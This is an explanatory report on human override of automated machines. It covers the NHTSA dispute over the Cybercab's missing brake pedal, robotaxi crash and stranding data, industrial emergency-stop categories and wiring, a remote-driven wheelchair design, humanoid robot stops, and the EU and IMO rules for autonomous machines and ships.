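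NHTSA's other decisions count against Tesla on this point. It exempted Zoox from the same standard and proposed to amend the pedal requirement. Neither step would have been necessary if the requirement did not apply. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that, after opening the audit, NHTSA said existing standards would remain in force until it had finished the changes. Axios found encouragement for Tesla in the Zoox decision, where NHTSA acknowledged limits to its authority over autonomous vehicles. Those limits may help Tesla with other standards, but it is hard to interpret the brake rule as not requiring a foot control.

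On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about the Cybercab that it had to answer under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the requests cover the brake pedal, the mirrors, and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla fitted a pedal for certification and then removed it, the company might have broken the rule against disabling required safety equipment.

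Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. The public version of its answer contains only the sentence "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Companies normally keep some information about software or suppliers secret, but secrecy is harder to justify for the legal argument that a car needs no brake pedal, since other makers have to follow the same rule. As of Rivers' report on 6 November, NHTSA had not announced a result.

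If the agency finds that the cars do not comply, Tesla may have to recall them. A new brake rule would help with future cars but not normally with those already built, because a car normally has to meet the standards in force when it was built. The outcome will also affect Tesla's competitors. If Tesla succeeds, Zoox will not have needed to apply for an exemption and accept its conditions.

### Approval under UN rules

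Under type approval, a maker cannot decide for itself that a steering or braking rule does not apply. In November 2025, the carmakers' association OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA proposed changes to Regulation 79, the UN steering rule, that would allow approval of automated vehicles without manual controls. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal and an amendment to it among the documents for a UN working party's meeting in January 2026.

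Some existing steering tests would still make sense for a car without a steering wheel. It should be able to complete figures of eight on its reserve power, because its computer needs working steering to reach a safe place. The limits on steering effort would be meaningless. The car would also have to send its red warning to the automated driving system, and probably to remote staff, instead of a driver.

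A separate UN regulation covers automated driving. Live in the Future reported in June 2026 that UNECE expected governments to approve it that month and that the EU had decided to vote in favour. A companion global technical regulation is meant for countries, such as the United States, that do not use type approval. NHTSA had asked for comments on the global text, and Consumer Reports (2026) responded in February. The United States would still have to write its own rule before that text could bind American manufacturers.

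Before a car with no steering wheel could be sold, it would have to satisfy the steering and brake regulations as well as have its driving system approved. This may slow makers down, but it also means that an authority reviews the lack of manual controls before the car carries passengers, which did not happen with the Cybercab.

### Should passengers be able to stop the car?

NHTSA argues that a brake pedal that directly overrides the automated system could be dangerous through "intentional or unintentional misuse by a vehicle passenger". A child might press the pedal on a motorway, or a drunk passenger might stamp on it in front of a lorry. Morrison has also argued that in a car never meant for a human driver, "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls". The US Chamber of Commerce supported the Zoox exemption in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition* (Crenshaw, 2026) and expected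 it to speed up the use of safe automated vehicles.

AAMVA wants cars to keep manual brakes that passengers and first responders can use and that take priority in an emergency. It objects that NHTSA would remove the pedal before deciding how a passenger's stop request should work with the automated brakes. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions, asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal and write enforceable standards for automated driving first.

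NHTSA and AAMVA are partly addressing different situations. NHTSA is concerned about a passenger interfering with a moving car. AAMVA is also concerned about a crew dealing with a car that has already stopped, where sudden braking is no danger. A control behind a locked panel that works only below walking pace would be of little use to a drunk passenger but could still help a fire crew.

Misuse is plausible, since even licensed drivers sometimes press the wrong pedal. But the accounts of the proposal by Sidley and Crowell & Moring give no figures on how often robotaxi passengers interfere with the controls. Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week in cars with a steering wheel and pedals, so its records should show how often passengers climb into the driver's seat or grab the wheel.

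A passenger's brake, like a driver's override, would help mainly in failures that develop slowly. A stop button could replace the brake in those cases, provided it does not rely on the software at fault.

### Crash rates and strandings

The best driverless crash data comes from Waymo. Live in the Future gives these crash rates for the 170.7 million miles Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to December 2025.

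| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | 92% lower |
| Airbag deployment | 0.28 | 1.63 | 83% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% lower |

Over that distance, Waymo's injury rate amounts to about 120 crashes, compared with about 670 at the human rate. For serious crashes, the figures are about three and 38. Because three is such a small number, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 98%. There is even less data on deaths, since human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance at the American average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles.

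The figures support NHTSA on one point, that a low crash rate does not require a passenger's brake. Waymo's passengers do not use the pedals, and the cars still crash far less often than human drivers do. But the figures do not show that removing the pedals is safe. A crew can still use the controls in a stalled Waymo, and the crash rate does not include cases where a car blocks an ambulance unless there is a collision. The figures are also of little use for judging the Cybercab, which uses different sensors and software.

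Zoox's fleet is still too small to show how its safety compares with that of human drivers. If 105 vehicles each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 3.8 million miles a year. Over that distance, human drivers would have about six crashes with an airbag deployment and fewer than one with a serious injury. Zoox could therefore learn fairly soon whether it has far more ordinary crashes than human drivers, but not how it compares on serious ones.

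The cases of stranded cars support AAMVA's position more than the crash rates do. In a July 2026 letter to developers, quoted by the Transportation Trades Department, NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. The agency had recorded cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares or smoke. NHTSA named no companies or incidents in the letter, according to CarPro, which mentions a Waymo in Dallas that partly blocked fire engines on their way to an apartment fire in May. In Wuhan, at least a hundred of Baidu's taxis stopped in the road on the evening of 31 March 2026 after what the police called a system failure.

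Both the Waymos and Baidu's taxis had steering wheels, but these did not prevent the obstruction. The controls help only if someone is free to use them, and Morrison has pointed out that crews do not bring extra people to an emergency (TTNews, 2026). A steering wheel can shorten a blockage, but software that keeps the car out of the way would save more time. NHTSA has not published how many strandings occur per million miles, so nobody can tell whether cars without controls block roads for longer.

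TTNews also reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended motorway service after some drove through construction zones at speed. A passenger who saw the cones could have requested a stop, but the car would have relied on the same software that had misread the road to carry out the request.

Pulling over can be the wrong response. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Nobody was on board to stop it, and a bystander could see that it had to stay still but had no control to keep it stopped.

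The evidence therefore supports giving people a simple way to stop the car and keep it stopped more than it supports giving passengers a brake pedal. The strongest case is for a separate, low-speed control that lets emergency crews move a stalled car. Neither the stop control nor the low-speed control would have to interfere with the driving that produced Waymo's low crash rates, and NHTSA could require both when it drops the brake pedal requirement.

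## Emergency stops on robots, work machines and ships

Factory machines had electronic controls long before cars did, but they kept one physical override, the emergency stop button. Unlike a robotaxi's stop button, it can cut the power without going through the machine's main software. Whether cutting the power makes anyone safer depends on what the machine does without it.

### Three ways to stop a machine

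The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 classifies stops by when the power goes off, as Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* explains.

| Category | What happens to the power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once | The motor cannot help to slow the machine |
| 1 | It stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The motor and its electronics have to work during the stop |
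| 2 | It stays on | An electronic fault could start the machine moving again |

Braking a machine with its motor before cutting the power can protect someone sooner than cutting the power first. If a factory trolley is moving at 2 metres per second and friction slows it at 0.2 m/s², a category 0 stop with no brake lets it roll for 10 seconds and 10 metres. If its motor can brake at 2 m/s², a category 1 stop takes 1 second and 1 metre.

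*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the standard for emergency stops, allows stop categories 0 and 1, and the designer chooses between them in a risk assessment. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must always be available and override every other function. The stop must not create new hazards, and a person must be able to press the button without first thinking through the consequences.

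The stop also has to last until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. A runaway train in Western Australia in November 2018 shows what can happen when a stop releases on its own. A disconnected cable had triggered the electronic brakes on a BHP iron ore train, and the driver got out to inspect the train. After an hour the electronic brakes released automatically, and the backup brakes failed to hold the train. It ran 92 kilometres with nobody on board before controllers deliberately derailed it. BHP said the driver should have applied the emergency air brake before getting out.

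ISO does not accept an emergency stop as a substitute for guards or as a way to prevent an unexpected start. In June 2016 Regina Elsea, a worker at the car-parts maker Ajin USA in Alabama, entered a robot's enclosure with colleagues to clear a fault. The robot started and fatally injured her. Ajin later pleaded guilty to violating the American rule on lockout, which means disconnecting a machine from its energy sources and locking the switch before anyone goes in. Lockout would have kept the robot still, whereas an emergency stop helps only after someone has noticed the danger and can reach the button.

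The person who presses the emergency stop may have to be a colleague of the person in danger. In 2021 a robot at Tesla's Texas factory pinned an engineer, who got free after another worker pressed the emergency stop, according to a 2023 report by The Information, a technology news site. Such cases cannot show how often emergency stops work, because a stop that prevents an injury seldom makes the news.

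### From the button to the motor

In a typical hardwired circuit, a small current flows through closed contacts behind the button while the machine is allowed to run. The current holds an electromagnetic switch, the contactor, closed against a spring. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart and stops the current, so the spring opens the contactor and cuts power to the motor. A broken wire also stops the current, so it shuts down the machine instead of disabling the button.

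Heavy current can weld a contactor shut, so designers put two in series, either of which can cut the power alone. They also wire a monitoring contact on each into the start circuit. If one contactor welds, the other still stops the machine, and the monitoring contact on the welded one prevents a restart. But the monitoring reveals a weld only when the contactors are supposed to open, so the first failure can go undetected in a machine that runs for months without stopping.

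Many motor drives now cut the torque electronically. A function called safe torque off (STO) blocks the signals that switch the drive's power transistors, so the motor cannot turn the machine. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches STO to category 0 and a timed function, SS1-t, to category 1. In SS1-t, the drive brakes the motor and then applies STO when a timer runs out, whether or not the motor has slowed. If the trolley's drive failed to brake and the timer was set to 1 second, the trolley would travel 2 metres at full speed and then roll another 10 metres.

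A wireless stop has no wire to interrupt, so the handset usually sends repeated messages that allow the machine to run, and the receiver cuts the power if the messages stop arriving. With a time-out of half a second, a machine moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 centimetres before it begins to stop.

| Type of stop | What has to work | Can a fault in the main computer block it? |
|---|---|---|
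| Hardwired | The button and at least one contactor | No |
| STO in the motor drive | The button and the drive's safety circuit | No, if that circuit is separate |
| Wireless, with its own power cut | The receiver, its timer and its output switch | No |
| A message to the main computer | The computer, its software and the path to the actuator | Yes |

Outsiders can also forge the radio signals of some remote controls. In 2019 the security company Trend Micro showed this for several industrial models, including some for cranes. An attacker could move the machine, or keep sending the stop command so that nobody could use it.

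### A wheelchair whose stop button depends on firmware

In *AVD*, Chandra, Thareja and George (2026) describe a design for an electric wheelchair that a remote helper can drive over the internet. They tested parts of it on a small vehicle with about $335 of components. A general-purpose computer handles the cameras, the laser scanner and the helper's commands, and a simpler microcontroller, the safety controller, runs the motors.

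The design ranks everything that can affect the chair's movement:

1. The emergency stop button.
2. The obstacle sensors, which may stop the chair but never start or steer it.
3. The occupant's joystick.
4. The remote helper's commands.

The button connects directly to the safety controller, so a frozen main computer cannot block it. But stopping the motors still depends on the safety controller's firmware. If the controller freezes with its motor output switched on, pressing the button does nothing. Chandra and colleagues call this a design gap, and a hardwired power cut that would work without the controller is still pending.

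The chair's main computer is supposed to send a "heartbeat" message every 100 milliseconds. After five missed messages, or 500 milliseconds, the safety controller puts the drive in neutral, and a second later it applies the brake. The chair is meant for speeds below 2 km/h (0.56 metres per second). At 2 km/h, it would travel 28 centimetres before going into neutral and, if it did not slow down, 83 centimetres before the brake came on. The laser scanner is connected to the main computer, so if that computer freezes, the chair also loses its obstacle detection.

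The one-second delay between neutral and braking could matter more on a ramp. If the wheels turned freely in neutral, a slope of 1 in 12 would increase the chair's speed by up to 0.8 metres per second in that time, more than doubling it.

The remote helper cannot stop the chair as quickly as a stop button within reach could. The front camera picture arrives 400 to 600 milliseconds late, and a command takes another 200 to 350 milliseconds. If the helper needs a second to react, the chair travels about a metre after an obstacle appears, even if it then stops instantly.

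Chandra and colleagues specified the time-outs but have not tested them. They did test the laser scanner. The software registered something nearby in all 1,878 scans with a test object in front of the scanner, but also in all 147 scans without one, because of walls and furniture. The test therefore does not show that the software can recognize an obstacle. The scanner covers only one horizontal slice and would miss a staircase going down.

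In one unplanned fault, a loose wire cut off the tilt sensor on rough ground for up to 2.06 seconds, four times the intended limit. The team had not yet built the monitor that should have responded. They have also not connected the system to a commercial wheelchair or tested it with disabled users.

### Raised loads and balancing robots

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires that a raised load not creep dangerously or fall unexpectedly, even if the power fails completely. Hoists commonly hold their loads with brakes that springs apply and electricity releases. On hydraulic lifts, valves can trap the oil in the cylinders. A magnet that holds a workpiece may instead need its power kept on, and ISO notes that magnetic chucks may have to keep working during an emergency stop.

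No simple brake keeps a two-legged robot upright, because it balances by constantly moving its joints. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at

√(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second

or about 25 km/h. A robot whose joints went limp would probably crumple instead and land more gently, but bystanders could not easily predict where.

A category 1 stop could let the robot crouch or lie down before the power goes off. But that takes time and flat ground, and it relies on the balance software, which may be what has failed. A category 2 stop would keep the robot standing, but the emergency-stop standard does not allow it. A category 0 stop works even if the software has failed, but the person pressing the button would have to consider whether the robot might fall on someone, and the standard is meant to keep them from having to make that kind of judgment.

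The engineers' association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when standing still. A proposal to ISO for a new standard identified the same gap, noting that the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude balancing robots and that those for industrial robots do not cover the risks of moving around. Development of a standard began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work.

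The result so far is a committee draft, ISO/CD 25785-1. According to ISO's *Robotics*, it covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The published summary mentions the hazard but does not specify which kind of stop the robots should have. It also leaves out homes and public places, where bystanders are least likely to know to stand clear.

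Two stops would probably work better than one. The first could cut off the software that chooses the robot's tasks, such as a language model, while a simpler controller keeps the robot balanced or lowers it to the floor. The second would cut all power if that controller had failed too. People would still have to know which to press, unless the robot switched from the first to the second automatically.

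### Tractors, excavators and boom lifts

Many tractors and wheeled loaders have had no steering shaft for decades. The steering wheel turns a metering unit that sends oil to the steering cylinders. If the engine stops, the unit can usually work as a hand pump, so the driver can still steer, though with much more effort. Satellite guidance often adds an electrically controlled valve beside this unit and leaves the manual fallback in place. A machine that the driver steers only by an electronic joystick needs a second electronic channel and a reserve supply of oil pressure instead.

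A tracked excavator steers by running its tracks at different speeds. In older models, the driver's levers send low-pressure oil to the main valves, while in some newer ones they send electrical signals. Either way, the engine-driven pump supplies the force. Releasing the levers stops the machine, and a lockout lever beside the seat disables the hydraulic controls.

For machines with power-assisted steering, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires only that the driver can still steer "during the time required to stop" after the power supply fails. A loader that brakes from 40 km/h at 3 m/s² stops in less than 4 seconds. The UN test for by-wire cars requires enough reserve energy for 36 minutes of slow driving. The shorter requirement makes sense on a building site, where a machine can normally stop in place, but less sense on a busy road. The Machinery Regulation does not cover the steering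 of cars or farm tractors, which have their own EU rules.

The regulation's section on stopping, including emergency stop buttons, does not apply to driving the machine from place to place. Instead, the machine needs a main brake and, where safety requires it, an emergency brake with a fully independent control. The regulation therefore requires a fallback that slows the moving machine, not just a way to cut its power.

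Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation*, studied electronic faults in a 6.65-tonne boom lift, a vehicle with a work platform on a long arm. A joystick sends commands to a computer, which controls hydraulic valves for the wheels and steering. In simplified form, they describe a faulty valve signal as

u = (1 − ε)·u_command + ε·u_stuck

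where ε runs from 0 for a healthy valve signal to 1 for one that no longer responds. If ε is 0.3 and u_stuck is zero, the valve receives 70% of the command, and the computer can compensate by asking for 43% more. If ε is 1, nothing the computer sends has any effect, and Heydari Shahna and colleagues say that work must halt immediately.

If the valve has stuck open, the computer cannot close it to stop the wheel, so someone has to stop the machine another way, such as by shutting off the engine that drives the pump. The lift's top speed is 0.36 metres per second, so it would move less than half a metre in the second this might take. Shutting off the pump could strand a worker in the air, so such lifts normally have a separate way to lower the platform.

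### EU rules for machines that work alone

The Machinery Regulation distinguishes between a driver, who may control a machine from a distance, and a supervisor, who watches an autonomous machine remotely but not continuously. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. These actions must be possible only when the supervisor can see the machine's movements and working area, directly or through a camera, and when its protective devices are working. The machine must not operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

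The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, so the supervisor is an additional safeguard. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or both. A steering failure must not affect its safety. If the machine can learn or change its own behaviour, it must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

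Remote-controlled machines, which have a driver rather than a supervisor, must stop automatically when the driver loses control, when a stop signal arrives, when the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part, or when no validation signal arrives within a set time. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose that time.

The regulation does not apply until 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) and a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly both confirm this. Some older guides give 14 January, the date in the text before a correction in July 2023.

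Detailed rules for AI will take longer. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, says an EU law in force since July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation. Until then, the regulation's general safety requirements will apply to a machine that uses AI to detect people, but there will be no detailed requirements for the AI.

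### Ships that keep moving without power

A large ship has no useful equivalent of a category 0 stop. International manoeuvring standards normally allow a ship up to 15 times its own length to stop, even with the engine in full reverse, which is 4.5 kilometres for a ship 300 metres long. The crew therefore needs to keep steering after a failure.

SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, requires a second steering position in the compartment that houses the rudder machinery. If the bridge controls fail, crew members go there, disconnect those controls and work the steering gear directly, on orders from the bridge. Disconnecting the controls physically overrides the bridge electronics, but moving a large ship's rudder still takes hydraulic power. Crews must practise this procedure at least every three months. SOLAS also requires auxiliary steering gear that can swing the rudder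 from 15 degrees on one side to 15 degrees on the other within 60 seconds while the ship travels at half speed or 7 knots, whichever is greater.

The local control position helps little when a failure leaves the crew only minutes to respond. On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power as it left Baltimore. Power came back and failed again, and about four minutes after the first blackout the ship hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six road workers. A ship moving at 8 knots covers about a kilometre in that time. The NTSB traced the first blackout to a loose signal wire. The *Dali* had also lost its main engine, and a rudder is much less effective without the flow of water from the propeller.

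In May 2026 the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, adopted the MASS Code, a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The master, or captain, keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when working ashore. Da Luz's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* says this changes where the master works but not the job itself.

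Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that crew members on board and ashore should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions and "intervene or override the system, if required". NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses a late draft, notes that the code defines autonomous ships as those whose systems can work without human assistance or interaction. The two provisions are compatible if a person only needs to be able to step in. But a person ashore depends on a communications link and the ship's computers to do so, which makes the override electronic.

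The code therefore also has a section on the fallback state, the condition a ship should enter when it can no longer operate normally. In open water, slowing down and holding position might be enough. In a narrow channel, the ship may have to keep steering. Holding position also takes power, which a ship in the *Dali*'s situation would not have.

Autonomous ships still have to comply with SOLAS, but on a ship with no crew, nobody can walk to the steering compartment when the link fails. Someone would have to board first, which could take hours at sea. IMO plans a trial phase to gather experience with the voluntary code, and expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in 2032.
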